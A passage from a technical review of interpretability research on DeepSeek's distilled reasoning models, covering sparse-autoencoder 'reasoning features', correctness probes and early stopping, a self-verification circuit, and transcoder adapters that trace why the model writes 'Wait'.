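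3. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts, for example three words at the start, and compared the feature's activity with that in 500 ordinary texts without the insertion. They tried eight ways of inserting and used the one with the largest effect.

They classed an effect as small if d was at least 0.2, medium from 0.5 and large from 0.8. The table shows the number of features in each class for the 8B Llama pair, first with mathematics traces as the reasoning text and then with step-by-step answers to general questions.

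| Model | Reasoning text | Large | Medium | Small | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | Mathematics | 46 | 12 | 19 | 23 |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | General | 25 | 14 | 20 | 41 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Mathematics | 37 | 18 | 28 | 17 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | General | 26 | 17 | 24 | 33 |

Across the 14 main combinations of model, layer and text, between 45% and 90% of the features responded to the inserted words. This includes features with small effects, whose activity with and without the words still overlapped heavily. The share with a large effect was between 23% and 66%.

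The base model's features also separated reasoning from ordinary text at least as well as the distilled model's, with an average d of 0.85 compared with 0.68 on mathematics. The two autoencoders differ in size, layer and training text, so the figures aren't strictly comparable. Still, a feature evidently doesn't have to come from reasoning training to separate reasoning text from other text.

#### A feature that passes the score and fails the test

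In an invented example, a feature has an activity of 10 on each of Galichin and colleagues' ten words, whatever the context, and 0 on everything else. Each window around a word has six tokens, so the feature's average activity near the words is 10/6, or about 1.7. If the averages of all the features add up to 100, its share is 1.7%. It is equally active on all ten words, so $H$ is 1, and it is never active elsewhere, so nothing is subtracted. Its score is 0.017, more than a thousand times the average feature's share of 1/65,536, so it would easily make the top 200.

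If "wait", "maybe" and "alternatively" are all among the ten, putting them in front of a notice about library opening hours raises the feature's activity to 10, though the notice contains no reasoning. If one ordinary text in ten already contained such a word, adding the three words to every text raises the average activity from 1 to 10. The standard deviation falls from 3 to 0, and the pooled value is about 2.1, so d is 9/2.1, about 4.2. Ma and colleagues would class the feature as token-driven. The factor $H$ protects the score against features for a single word, but not against a feature for hesitation words in general.

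#### Features that survived the inserted words

Ma and colleagues gave a sample of the features with negligible effects a second test. Gemini 3 Pro guessed what each feature detected, then wrote ordinary text that should activate the feature and reworded reasoning passages so that they should not. None of the 248 features tested in the main experiments, including 40 from R1-Distill-Llama-8B, met the team's definition of a genuine reasoning feature. For example, feature 13167 in Gemma-3-4B is active on "I" in the phrase "First, I need to", but it was also strongly active in a passage about removing the core of an apple.

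This second test is less convincing than the first. Some of the "non-reasoning" texts contain a little reasoning, such as using the pre-drilled holes to work out which board of a bookshelf goes at the bottom. Some of the rewordings removed the reasoning along with the phrasing, including one that only states where ethical risks in AI arise.

The 64-token limit weakens both tests as evidence about backtracking. In their appendix, Ma and colleagues describe the samples as truncated, which suggests they used only the openings of the traces. At that point, a model is usually still restating the problem and has little to backtrack from. That may be why so many of the features they show respond to planning phrases.

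### The label and the causal effect

Ma and colleagues' results show that a feature can be much more active in reasoning text without being a reasoning feature. The results don't establish what any of Galichin and colleagues' 46 features represents, because Ma and colleagues used the same dictionary but picked features by Cohen's d. The 46 features had also been checked by hand. But ReasonScore selects for activity around particular words by design, so there is no reason to expect the features it picks to do better on the test. The dictionary and the test code are both public, and testing the 46 features would take little work.

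The steering results don't depend on how the features are labeled, because a measured effect on length or accuracy is causal whatever the vector represents. Ma and colleagues accept this, and point out that steering a "wait" detector could make the model write "wait" more often, which would change how it continues. They steered only three features themselves, all in Gemma-3-12B, so their results provide little evidence about R1-Distill-Llama-8B. Accuracy on GPQA fell from 37.9% to between 13.6% and 33.3%, and accuracy on AIME fell for two features and stayed level for the third.

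A high ReasonScore doesn't guarantee a useful effect either. In *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering*, Fang, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained their own autoencoder on the last layer of R1-Distill-Llama-8B and tested whether its features could induce strategies such as backtracking. Only 33% of the features picked by ReasonScore could do so, compared with 61% of those picked for directly raising the scores of strategy keywords.

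Fang and colleagues' best backtracking feature increased backtracking in 69% of AIME cases, as judged by three language models. Raising the keywords' probabilities directly did so in only 30%. They infer that the features encode strategies and not just keywords. This doesn't quite follow, because the feature's vector is added to the output of the last layer. No later layer processes the result, so at each step the vector can only change the probabilities of possible next words. It may work better than the keyword list because it changes probabilities across the whole vocabulary in a more suitable pattern.

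Galichin and colleagues do not seem to have answered the criticism directly. Their AAAI paper appeared in March 2026, two months after the criticism, but doesn't discuss it. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues, 2026), which five of them co-wrote in February, has a related message. It compared normal autoencoders with ones whose directions had to stay close to their random starting values. The restricted versions did about as well on how accurately a language model could describe their features (0.87 against 0.90) and on targeted edits to a model's output (0.73 against 0.72). In artificial data with 3,200 known features, three of four common designs recovered 7–9% of the features while accounting for 71% of the variance.

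Korznikov and colleagues ran their experiments on Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3-8B, not on a distilled model, and they present the results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate autoencoders, not of autoencoders themselves. The results still weaken two pieces of evidence for the 46 features. The autoencoder behind those features explains 84.2% of the variance in the activations, but that doesn't guarantee that it found the directions the model uses. And a feature's top passages could look like uncertainty or reflection to a reader even if the autoencoder had learned very little.

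## Whether a distilled model represents that its own answer is right

A feature that is active whenever a model checks its work doesn't show that the model can tell right answers from wrong ones. Suppose a distilled model has just reached the answer 28. It may write "let me double-check" only out of habit. Its activations may differ depending on whether 28 is correct, even if it writes no check, and an observer could then read the correctness from them. That difference may or may not affect whether the model stops or carries on. The verification feature in Baek and Tegmark's crosscoders is active where the text contains a check, but this doesn't show whether the model has any information about the result. *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing* finds that newly learned verification doesn't cause the 7B Qwen model to write "wait".

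### Probing the intermediate answers

A probe is a small classifier that researchers train on a model's activations to predict something about the text. Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Know When They're Right*, trained probes to predict whether an answer is correct. They used QwQ-32B and all the R1-Distill models except the 14B one, and proceeded as follows:

1. Each model solved problems from three mathematics sets (GSM8K, MATH and AIME, from easiest to hardest) and a set of logic questions called KnowLogic.
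2. The team split each trace into paragraphs and started a new chunk at any paragraph with a cue such as "wait", "alternatively" or "double-check".
3. Gemini 2.0 Flash extracted the intermediate answer from each chunk and compared it with the reference answer. The team merged chunks without an answer into a neighbouring one.
4. They recorded the last layer's activation $h$ at the final token of each chunk and trained a probe to predict Gemini's verdict from it.

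The simplest version of the probe is linear:

$$p = \sigma(w \cdot h + b), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

A linear probe takes a weighted sum of the model's activations, adds a bias $b$, and applies a sigmoid to get $p$, the estimated probability that the answer is right. The weights $w$ and the bias are learned in training. For example, if $w = (1, -0.5)$, $b = -1$ and the activation is $(4, 2)$, the total is $4 - 1 - 1 = 2$ and $p$ is about 0.88. For the distilled models, 13 of the 20 selected probes were linear, and the rest had one small hidden layer.

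The team judged the probes partly by AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between the scores and the share of answers that are right. If the probe gives ten answers a score of 0.8 and seven are right, the gap is 0.1. The table shows the results on MATH.

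| Distilled model | Correct answers in training data | Probe accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-1.5B | 68% | 84% | 0.04 |
| Qwen-7B | 80% | 87% | 0.03 |
| Llama-8B | 77% | 80% | 0.03 |
| Qwen-32B | 84% | 89% | 0.06 |
| Llama-70B | 83% | 89% | 0.07 |

The accuracies are less impressive than they look, because most intermediate answers are correct. The probe for the 8B Llama scored 80%, but always predicting "correct" would have scored about 77% if the test data resembled the training data. The same probe's AUC of 0.84 is better evidence of a real signal. Zhang and colleagues say every AUC is above 0.7 and every calibration error is below 0.1, but their tables include an AUC of 0.67 for this model on KnowLogic and calibration errors of up to 0.14 on AIME.

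To find out whether a probe had learned something general, they also tested it on the other datasets. These are the AUCs for the 8B Llama, with calibration errors in brackets:

| Trained on | GSM8K | MATH | AIME | KnowLogic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.82 (0.05) | 0.80 (0.08) | 0.69 (0.25) | 0.56 (0.10) |
| MATH | 0.83 (0.04) | 0.84 (0.03) | 0.76 (0.28) | 0.63 (0.08) |
| KnowLogic | 0.77 (0.17) | 0.74 (0.19) | 0.81 (0.31) | 0.67 (0.07) |

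The probes transfer well between GSM8K and MATH. On AIME they still rank answers fairly well, but their scores no longer match the real success rate. Judging from the precision and recall of the model's probe trained on AIME, the model got only about one in eight AIME test answers right. A probe trained on easier problems would probably score such answers too high, even if it ranked them sensibly. All the AIME figures are rough because the test set has at most 30 problems.

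In the 8B Llama, a probe could partly predict whether the next answer would be correct before that answer appeared, using paragraphs early in the chunk. Its accuracy was about 65% a tenth of the way through the chunk, about 74% just before the end, and 79% at its peak.

#### Stopping early

Zhang and colleagues then stopped the 8B Llama's traces on MATH at the first answer the probe scored above a threshold. A threshold of 0.85 saved about 24% of the tokens and lowered accuracy from the full traces' 88.6% to 88.2%. A threshold of 0.9 saved 19% and left accuracy unchanged. Stopping after a fixed number of answers gave about 82.5% accuracy, compared with 87.4% for the probe at a similar number of tokens.

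They conclude that the model has information about whether its answer is correct but doesn't fully use it. The model might use some of it, stopping more readily after right answers while still checking too much. DeepSeek kept traces whose final answer was correct, however many unnecessary checks they contained, so the distilled models probably learned excessive checking from them.

Much of the checking also seems possible to cut without knowing whether the answer is right. When Zhu and colleagues steered R1-Distill-Qwen-7B against their reflection vector on MATH500, its answers became 32% shorter and accuracy fell from 92.7% to 91.2%. The probe's advantage over simply discouraging reflection may therefore be small, though the two experiments used different models and can't be compared exactly.

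The saving may also be harder to achieve on difficult problems. In *ChainSearch*, Nwadike, Zuhri and colleagues (2026) found that 56.7% of R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's traces on AIME 2025 ran past 10,000 tokens, the limit in the early-stopping experiment.

### What else a probe could be reading

A probe can get a good AUC by detecting which problems are easy, even if it doesn't detect whether the answer is right. Suppose half the problems are easy, and the model gets 90% of the easy ones and 30% of the hard ones right. A probe that detects only whether a problem is easy would have an AUC of 0.81, which is close to the scores for the 8B Llama on GSM8K and MATH.

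The remedy is to compare right and wrong attempts at the same problem. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Yuan, Su et al., 2026) did this with linear probes trained on complete traces. For R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, the ordinary AUC was 0.852 on 200 new problems. But within single problems, wrong traces didn't get higher error scores than right ones, and if anything got slightly lower ones. Only 14 problems had both kinds of trace, so there may still be a real signal, but the high AUC doesn't prove that this model evaluates its answers. In the ordinary models tested this way, wrong traces got higher error scores than right ones on the same problem.

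*Rethinking Reasoning Paths as Phase-Structured Trajectories* (2026) raises the same objection to correctness probes in general, and samples 32 traces per question to get around it. As Nwadike and colleagues point out, MATH was public before the distilled models were trained, so a probe could also be partly detecting memorised answers.

The written trace also contains evidence of whether the answer is right. *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (Subhnil, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) compares a probe with a classifier that uses eleven features of the trace, such as sentence length and the frequency of checking. The probe's AUC was 0.81 on both the 4B and 8B Qwen3 reasoning models, while the text classifier's was 0.78 on the 4B model and 0.77 on the 8B. *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026) also finds that a trained reader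 of the text does about as well as a probe, in models of a different design. Yuan and colleagues found a much larger gap at the first reasoning step of Qwen2.5-3B, where the probe scored 0.79 and the text classifier 0.59, but their text classifier used only word frequencies. Zhang and colleagues report no text baseline for the R1-Distill models, so it is unclear how much their probes add to what a careful reader could infer from the text.

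Detecting that a trace is wrong also does not identify what went wrong. Subhnil and colleagues restarted the 8B model from many points in its failed traces to find where it could no longer reach a correct answer. Their probe scored 81% of the traces ruined by a single step as probably correct, compared with 47% of the failed traces that had remained recoverable throughout. No single probe located the step that ruined a trace better than a rule that picked a late step based on the trace's length.

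In Zhang and colleagues' R1-Distill experiments, the probe might detect the model's decision to stop reasoning instead of the information behind that decision. They used the last layer, whose output directly determines the next word, and each chunk ends either just before a cue such as "wait" or where the reasoning ends. If the model tends to stop after right answers, a probe could learn to predict correctness by detecting that the model is about to stop. Probing earlier layers, and comparing only chunks that continue with "wait", would help to separate the two explanations.

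### Whether distillation added the signal

To measure what DeepSeek's training added, researchers would have to probe the base model too. Zhang and colleagues compared the distilled model with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on MATH. The probe on the Instruct model did much worse, even when both probes predicted only whether final answers were correct. They suggest that training on long reasoning traces may strengthen self-verification.

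But the Instruct model isn't the distilled model's base, and each model was evaluated on its own outputs. The Instruct model wrote one short solution per problem, so its probe had at most about 1,000 training examples, while the distilled model's had 6,259 chunks. Short solutions may also contain fewer signs of trouble than long traces.

Other results make it unlikely that the signal comes entirely from reasoning training. Yuan and colleagues measured AUCs of 0.811 for Llama-3.1-8B and 0.956 for Qwen2.5-3B, compared with 0.852 for R1-Distill-Qwen-7B. These models also wrote their own solutions, so differences in how often they succeed could affect the scores. However, *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) found that changes in activations over time and across layers differed clearly between correct and incorrect runs in a reasoning model, but differed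 little in an ordinary model.

A fair comparison would run Llama-3.1-8B and R1-Distill-Llama-8B over the same traces and train a probe on each at the same tokens. None of these studies does that for correctness. Zhu and colleagues come closest, but they looked at whether the model was about to write "wait". In both a general Qwen2.5 model and a distilled one, the activations underlying their reflection vectors differed clearly depending on whether "wait" came next. Both models evidently carry information about when a check is likely to come, but since a check can follow a right answer as well as a wrong one, this doesn't show that either model represents whether its answer is right.

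### A verification circuit in a smaller model

Researchers know much more about how checking works in a model that does only one task. For *The Geometry of Self-Verification in a Task-Specific Reasoning Model*, Lee, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-3B with RL on CountDown, a puzzle in which the model must combine three or four numbers to reach a target. The trained model tried one combination after another and marked each with "(this works)" or, if it missed a target of 28, for example, "(not 28)", so the researchers knew exactly where each verdict would appear.

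To trace how the model judges its own answer, the researchers first trained linear probes, which could tell solved from unsolved attempts with over 90% accuracy in most layers. They then looked for the parts of the MLP layers that write in the directions the probes had found. Many of these parts promote words such as "success" or the Chinese for "failed". Turning off the "success" parts made the model less certain, but it usually still recognised a correct solution.

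They also worked forwards from the target number in the prompt. Each layer has several attention heads, each of which draws on earlier tokens in its own way. When the model had reached a correct solution, 33 of its 576 heads gave at least a tenth of their attention to the target. Turning off all 33, or just three of them in layer 17, almost always stopped the model from accepting a correct solution. Instead, it called correct solutions wrong and kept searching. The team chose those three heads because their weights most strongly activate the "success" parts. As a control, they also turned off random heads.

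Plausibly, the heads compare the result with the target, their output activates MLP parts that represent success, and the model then writes "this works" and stops. Removing this information changes what the model does next, which shows that the model uses it. But CountDown is unusually easy to check because the prompt contains the target, whereas most mathematics problems offer nothing to compare the answer with. Other ways of scoring the heads also found different small groups whose removal disabled checking, so these three heads are not the whole circuit.

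Lee and colleagues also tested an R1-Distill model, the 14B Qwen, with five worked examples in the prompt so that it would use the same format. They turned off 351 of its 1,920 heads, but the result was less clear. In most cases the model first called a correct solution wrong, then wrote "Wait" and accepted it. Either the distilled model has other ways to check, or the intervention left part of the mechanism working. Turning off 18% of a model's heads is also much less targeted than turning off three.

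They did not test Qwen2.5-14B, so this experiment can't show what distillation changed. They did test the base of their own RL model, and turning off the 33 heads disrupted its checking too, though often only temporarily. Turning off the three heads had a weaker effect. They suggest that RL strengthened an existing mechanism and concentrated it in fewer heads.

### How the final answer draws on the trace

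*From Reasoning to Answer* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2025) examines a related question, whether the final answer depends on the trace at all, in the 1.5B, 7B and 8B distilled models. Making these models skip the trace lowered their accuracy on MATH500 by roughly ten points, compared with about five for the full R1.

They then looked for heads that attend strongly to the trace while the model writes its answer. These "reasoning-focus heads" are mostly in the middle layers, from 8 to 16 in the 8B Llama, for example. In many cases, a head's attention moves along the trace in step with the answer, starting at the beginning and often ending near a "wait" or "alternatively", where a solution is typically complete and a check begins. Sometimes the head attends to two solution attempts at once.

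One of these heads helped to explain a mistake by the 1.5B model. The expression should have simplified to 6r² − 4r − 24, but the model dropped the −24 because it wrote in its trace that the constant was 0. At that point, the head attended strongly to an earlier remark that 0r³ "is just 0, so we can ignore that". The model had apparently treated the missing cubic term as the constant. This explanation is reasonable, but attention alone doesn't prove that the head caused the error.

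For causal evidence, Zhang, Lin and colleagues used activation patching on pairs of simple questions, such as how many sides a pentagon has and how many a hexagon has. They replaced the activation at the answer's position in one trace with the one from the other trace, and measured how far the final answer moved. On their scale, 0 means no effect and 1 means the model switched completely to the other answer. The effect reached about 0.5. If the two prompts originally produced equal and opposite logit differences between 5 and 6, a score of 0.5 would leave the two answers tied. So one activation in the trace can have a large influence, but their claim that such changes "reliably" alter the answer is too strong for this figure.

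The patch had the largest effect in the earlier layers. In the middle layers, its effect faded at the trace token and grew at the last tokens before the answer, which suggests that the model copies the result forward in those layers. This shows that the distilled models use the content of their traces, but not that they use a judgement about whether that content is correct, because copying a wrong answer would look the same. The study didn't include base models, so these heads may have existed before distillation.

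### How to test whether the model uses the information

A probe can predict from a model's activations whether an answer is right even if the model doesn't use that information. Suppose an activation has two numbers, and the second is 1 for right answers and 0 for wrong ones. If every later layer uses only the first number, a probe can predict correctness perfectly from the second, but changing the second number won't affect the model's output.

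A direct test would pause a trace just after the model proposes an answer, change only the component of the activations that the probe reads, and let the model continue. If the model uses this information, shifting the component towards "correct" should make the model stop more often, even when the answer is wrong, and shifting it towards "incorrect" should make the model check right answers more often. Removing the component should weaken the link between whether an answer is correct and what the model does next. Shifting the activations by the same amount in random directions would show how much of these effects any disturbance could cause.

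Accuracy is a poor outcome measure for such a test, because making a model treat its answer as right doesn't make the answer right. This limits what two negative results can show. Yuan and colleagues steered Qwen2.5-3B and 7B away from an error direction and gained at most four points of accuracy. They call the signal "diagnostic, not causal" and extend this to reasoning models, although they didn't run these interventions on the distilled model. Nwadike and colleagues trained a model with three million parameters on a version of CountDown. Probes on this model reached an AUC of about 0.94 by the end of a trace, but the best settings in the main steering tests corrected only 5 of 256 answers and made 3 or 4 others wrong. Both results show that these directions are of little use for improving answers, but the models could still use the same information to decide when to stop.

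Interventions have been more successful at changing a model's decisions. *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports that steering a model's internal confidence changed how often it declined to answer. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) had Qwen3-8B check solutions step by step, and steering just before each check could make the model more likely to accept the step or more likely to reject it. This effect could come from a general leaning towards "yes" or "no" rather than information about the particular step.

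The closest evidence for the R1-Distill models comes from Cheng and colleagues, who found that steering confidence in R1-Distill-Qwen-32B changed how likely it was to hesitate after a proposed answer. But they derived their steering vector from the model's stated confidence, which can be high even when the answer is wrong. The experiment could be repeated in both this model and its base, using a direction that separates right from wrong answers to the same problem. This would test whether the distilled model acts on correctness and whether it learned to do so from DeepSeek's data.

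## Transcoder adapters: what changed in the MLP layers of the 7B Qwen model

In *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, Nathan Hu, Jake Ward (first author of the backtracking study on the 8B Llama) and two colleagues looked for the computations that DeepSeek's training changed. Probing can show that a distilled model's activations contain some information, but it can't identify these changes. They replaced the MLPs in R1-Distill-Qwen-7B with the original ones from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, then trained a small sparse network at each layer to approximate what the training had changed in the MLP's computation.

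### Building the adapters

Unlike a sparse autoencoder, a transcoder takes an MLP's input and predicts the MLP's output, so its features describe a step of computation. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (2024) reports training them on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters, where they did at least as well as sparse autoencoders on sparsity, accuracy and readability. But a transcoder for a whole MLP of the distilled model would mostly describe things that Qwen2.5-Math-7B could already do. The team therefore trained theirs only on the difference:

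1. Start from the distilled model and keep its attention layers, embeddings and everything else outside the MLPs.
2. Replace each of its 28 MLPs with the base model's MLP from the same layer. The result is the "hybrid".
3. Next to each base MLP, add an adapter that reads the same input, and add its output to the MLP's output.
4. Train only the adapters, until the whole network behaves like the distilled model.

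For an input $x$, the adapter $T$ computes

$$a(x) = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad T(x) = W_{\text{dec}}\,a(x) + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The list $a(x)$ holds the activity of each of the layer's 8,192 features, and the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$ are their decoder vectors. Layer $\ell$ of the rebuilt network then works like this:

$$\hat h'_\ell = \hat h_{\ell-1} + \text{Attn}_{\text{distilled}}(\hat h_{\ell-1})$$

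$$\hat h_\ell = \hat h'_\ell + \text{MLP}_{\text{base}}(\hat h'_\ell) + T(\hat h'_\ell)$$

Suppose that for some token the base MLP outputs (2, 1) and the distilled model's MLP outputs (2.6, 1.8). The adapter has to supply the difference, (0.6, 0.8), which a single feature pointing in that direction could do with an activity of 1. Where the two MLPs give the same output, every feature can stay at zero.

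Transcoder adapters avoid the main problem with crosscoders. An adapter doesn't have to represent what the two models share, so researchers don't have to use the lengths of decoder vectors to sort its features into old and new.

#### The training loss

The team minimised a sum of five terms:

$$L = L_{\text{output}} + L_{\text{state}} + L_{\text{bridge}}^{r \to t} + L_{\text{bridge}}^{t \to r} + \lambda L_{\text{sparsity}}$$

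The first is the KL divergence between the two networks' next-token predictions. The second compares the residual streams, layer by layer, relative to their size:

$$L_{\text{state}} = \sum_\ell \frac{\|\hat h_\ell - h_\ell\|^2}{\|h_\ell\|^2}$$

Without this term, the adapters could reach the right prediction by a route that the distilled model doesn't take.

The two bridging losses switch networks partway through. In one, the rebuilt network runs up to some layer, the distilled model finishes the computation, and the loss is the KL divergence from the distilled model's normal prediction. In the other, the distilled model runs first and the rebuilt network finishes. Each of the 28 layers can be original or rebuilt, which gives about 268 million possible mixtures. The bridging losses cover only those with a single switch. To save computation, the team picked one random switching point per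 training step.

The bridging losses matter because two activations can be close overall but differ in the direction that later layers use. When the team trained an adapter without them, its residual stream still matched well, but the mixed networks made worse predictions, especially with adapters in the last layers.

The sparsity term is the usual L1 penalty. The team varied its weight λ to get five adapters that average 0.1 to 10 active features per token. Dictionaries for a whole MLP typically need 20 to 200. So the difference between the two models' MLPs is much easier to describe sparsely than either MLP.

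For training text, they used 50,000 reasoning traces by QwQ-32B, about 380 million tokens, because DeepSeek's own samples aren't public.

### How well the adapters match the distilled model

The team ran each network on 5 million tokens that the distilled model had generated and counted how often the network's most likely next token differed from the distilled model's.

| Network | Top-1 error |
|---|---|
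| Base model | 39.2% |
| Hybrid, no adapters | 28.5% |
| Adapters, 0.1 active features per token | 13.6% |
| Adapters, 10 active features per token | 9.2% |
| Hybrid with its MLPs fully fine-tuned | 8.5% |

The base model already matches the distilled model on six tokens out of ten, because much of any text is easy to predict. Using the distilled model's attention and embeddings reduces the error by about 11 points, and adding the adapters reduces it by another 15 to 19. The last row shows roughly the best result that any change to the MLPs could achieve with this training text.

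The adapters also seem to match the computation inside the network. The team used the adapters that average 1.4 active features to replace only the first few layers of the distilled model, only the last few, or just one. Replacing fewer layers brought the predictions closer to the distilled model's. If later adapters had been correcting the errors of earlier ones, some of these partial replacements should have done worse than replacing all the layers.

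Matching single tokens is easier than writing a solution thousands of tokens long. On four tests (AIME 2025, MATH500, GPQA Diamond and the AMC, an easier American competition), the 1.4 version averaged 55.2% accuracy and 7,216 tokens per response, while the hybrid without adapters averaged 29.4% and 1,237 tokens. According to the project page for *Transcoder Adapters for Reasoning-Model Diffing*, adapters typically recover 50–90% of the accuracy gain. The team also trained adapters for QwQ-32B and its base, Qwen2.5-32B, using traces from the right model, and these adapters nearly matched QwQ's accuracy.

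#### The weakness of the hybrid

The team takes the hybrid's poor results as evidence that changes to attention can't produce long reasoning by themselves. They tried to improve the hybrid, but worked examples in the prompt roughly halved its accuracy, and retraining its normalisation weights left the average at 29.9% and the responses just as short.

But the hybrid is also somewhat broken. The team cut off any response in which a repeated phrase filled more than a quarter of a 200-token window. This affected 0.2% of the distilled model's responses, 8.3% of those from the 1.4 adapters, and 31.6% of the hybrid's. The distilled attention layers were trained with different MLPs, so some of the hybrid's failures probably come from the mismatch. The comparison shows that the distilled model depends on its MLP changes, but not that the attention changes are minor. It would be useful to also test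 the opposite hybrid, with the base model's attention and the distilled model's MLPs.

### A census of the changes

Each adapter feature marks a set of inputs where the two models' MLPs give different outputs, so the list of features roughly describes what DeepSeek's training changed in the MLPs. The team used GPT-5-mini to classify the features of the 1.4 adapters. For each feature, they gave it up to ten passages where the feature was most active, along with the tokens that the feature makes more likely.

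About 48% of the features looked like ordinary language features, active on punctuation or common words. Another 37% concerned technical content in mathematics, science or code, and only 9% concerned the behaviour of reasoning models. These percentages are consistent with a total of about 175,000 features, so roughly a quarter of the 229,000 were probably active too rarely to classify.

The technical features are often very narrow. One activates on the name "Meerwein", which appears in the names of several chemical reactions, and another on the Greek letter α when a trace discusses the running time of a particular algorithm. One of the general language features activates on the pronouns "he/him", apparently because of a programming puzzle about printing them.

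The team sorted the reasoning features into three kinds:

- Output features make words such as "Wait" more likely.
- Simple input features are active on particular expressions, for example "error-prone".
- Abstract input features depend on the context. One is active in passages where a result contradicts the problem, such as when the model concludes that there would be no solution.

Nine percent is surprisingly small for the difference between a reasoning model and its base, but the figure depends on how the classes were defined. GPT-5-mini was instructed to label "therefore", "so" and "then" as general language and "let x be" as technical content. Only hesitation, self-correction, checking and thinking aloud counted as reasoning. The passages also all came from traces about mathematics, code and science, so one would expect many features to look technical.

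Some labels are probably also wrong. One "science" feature is active on the start of "methanal" and "methionine", but also on "Methuselah" in a text about a cellular automaton, so it may just detect the letters these words share. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini described a sample of features, then used each description to pick out new passages where the feature was active. It was right 82–84% of the time for passages with the strongest activity, but only 69–73% of the time for randomly chosen active passages, compared with 50% by chance. The labels therefore describe a feature's strongest activity better than its typical activity.

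For comparison, the team classified individual MLP neurons in the same way and found that around 3% were about reasoning in both the base and distilled models. DeepSeek's training evidently left most of the MLP computation unchanged.

#### What each class does

An earlier version of the paper concluded from the census that reasoning training works more through added domain knowledge than through mechanisms specific to reasoning. Feature counts are weak evidence for that, because a few features can matter more than many. The team then measured the effect of each class of features by adding it to a stripped-down network and, separately, removing it from the full set of adapters. The figures are averages over the four tests.

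| Class | Number of features | Accuracy when added | Length when added | Accuracy when removed | Length when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 16,200 | +3.1 | +2,729 | −2.9 | −4,422 |
| Technical content | 64,500 | +1.3 | +283 | −1.7 | −1,186 |
| General language | 84,700 | +2.0 | +898 | −2.7 | −2,240 |

The team conclude that the features unrelated to reasoning disproportionately affect accuracy rather than length. This is right as a ratio, since adding the reasoning features adds almost 900 tokens for each point of accuracy gained, while adding the technical ones adds a little over 200. But the reasoning features, by far the smallest class, also have the largest effect on accuracy in both directions. The classes differ in their effect on accuracy by only a point or two, and with this many questions and repetitions, chance alone can shift an average by about a point. So the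 table supports a difference in how the classes affect length, but not the idea that domain knowledge contributed more to accuracy than reasoning behaviour did.

The starting point for the additions averaged 46.5%, while the plain hybrid averaged 29.4% on the same four tests. This starting point was apparently the hybrid plus a set of prompt-formatting features, and the adapters' constant offsets ($b_{\text{dec}}$, which the network adds at every token) were presumably still in place. One or both of these must account for about 17 points, compared with 6.4 for the three classes added one at a time. They plausibly help the mismatched network treat the prompt as a question to answer and avoid falling into repetition. If so, a good part of the accuracy that the adapters recover has little to do with hesitation or knowledge of chemistry.

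On fixed traces, removing the reasoning features changed predictions most at "Wait", "So", "Hmm", "Alternatively" and "But", while removing the technical features changed them most at digits, equals signs and variables. Overall, removing the reasoning features changed predictions about as much as removing the general language features, which are five times as numerous.

### Why the model writes "Wait"

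The first problem of AIME 2025 asks for the sum of all bases b greater than 9 in which 17 divides 97. In base b, these numbers are b + 7 and 9b + 7. Since 9b + 7 = 9(b + 7) − 56, b + 7 must divide 56. Because b is greater than 9, b + 7 is greater than 16, so it must be 28 or 56. This makes b either 21 or 49, and the answer is 70.

The rebuilt network reached this answer after about 1,100 tokens. Its most likely next word was "Wait", even though the solution was correct. To find out why, the team drew an attribution graph, a diagram of how much each part of a network contributed to one prediction. This graph covers only what differs between the two models, whereas such graphs usually try to cover the whole computation. Its nodes are the tokens in the text, the active adapter features and the predicted word. The base MLPs only pass influence along and have no nodes of their own, so a connection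 between two nodes may run through many of them. The team calculated each connection's strength with relevance propagation, a method related to attribution patching that works backwards from the prediction.

The features that contributed most to "Wait" were output features for hesitation words. Very few other adapter features fed into them. Those that did were what the team call template features, which are active only on fixed parts of the prompt, such as the markers that open the user's turn and the reasoning trace. The rest of the output features' activity came from the text's tokens through the base model's computation. Hesitation words earlier in the trace also directly made "Wait" more likely. The team attributed this to induction, a common ability of language models to continue a text the way similar earlier passages continued.

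A template feature is active at the same place in every prompt, so it can't carry information about whether 70 is right. It works more like a switch that makes the later layers behave as a reasoning model. Once the switch is on, the base model's representations largely determine when the output features become active. The team think this supports the view that DeepSeek's training repurposed representations in the base model, as the experiments with base-derived backtracking vectors had suggested.

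#### No sign of newly learned checking

The graph contained no meaningful contribution from the "70" token and no adapter feature for verification or uncertainty. Similar graphs appeared when the model wrote "Wait" in the middle of its reasoning and when a typo in the prompt seemed to confuse it.

The adapters do contain features that look like checking, including the one for results that contradict the problem, but those features didn't cause "Wait" in these cases. The base MLPs could also have done the checking. If a base MLP had compared 70 with the problem's conditions and passed on a result, the graph would show only a connection from some tokens to an output feature. Methods of this kind also usually treat attention patterns as fixed, so they can miss a check that works by changing which tokens the model attends to.

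The choice of example also matters because "wait" has two uses, which *Oops, Wait* (2026) distinguishes by whether the word comes before or after the probability of the answer jumps. Before the jump, it tends to extend or revise the reasoning, as in "Wait, but actually", while afterwards it mostly introduces a double-check or a summary. The "Wait" after 70 is clearly the second kind, and habit alone could explain it. Kou and colleagues point out that researchers still disagree about the word's function. Some have found that reflection after an answer mostly confirms it, but others have found that the text changes direction at points where a probe detects a change in the model's belief. The most useful addition would be attribution graphs for traces in which "Wait" leads the model to correct a real mistake.

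### Removing and adding the hesitation features

Three or four graphs can't establish how a model behaves in general, so the team tested the explanation on whole responses. They picked out two groups of features by fixed rules:

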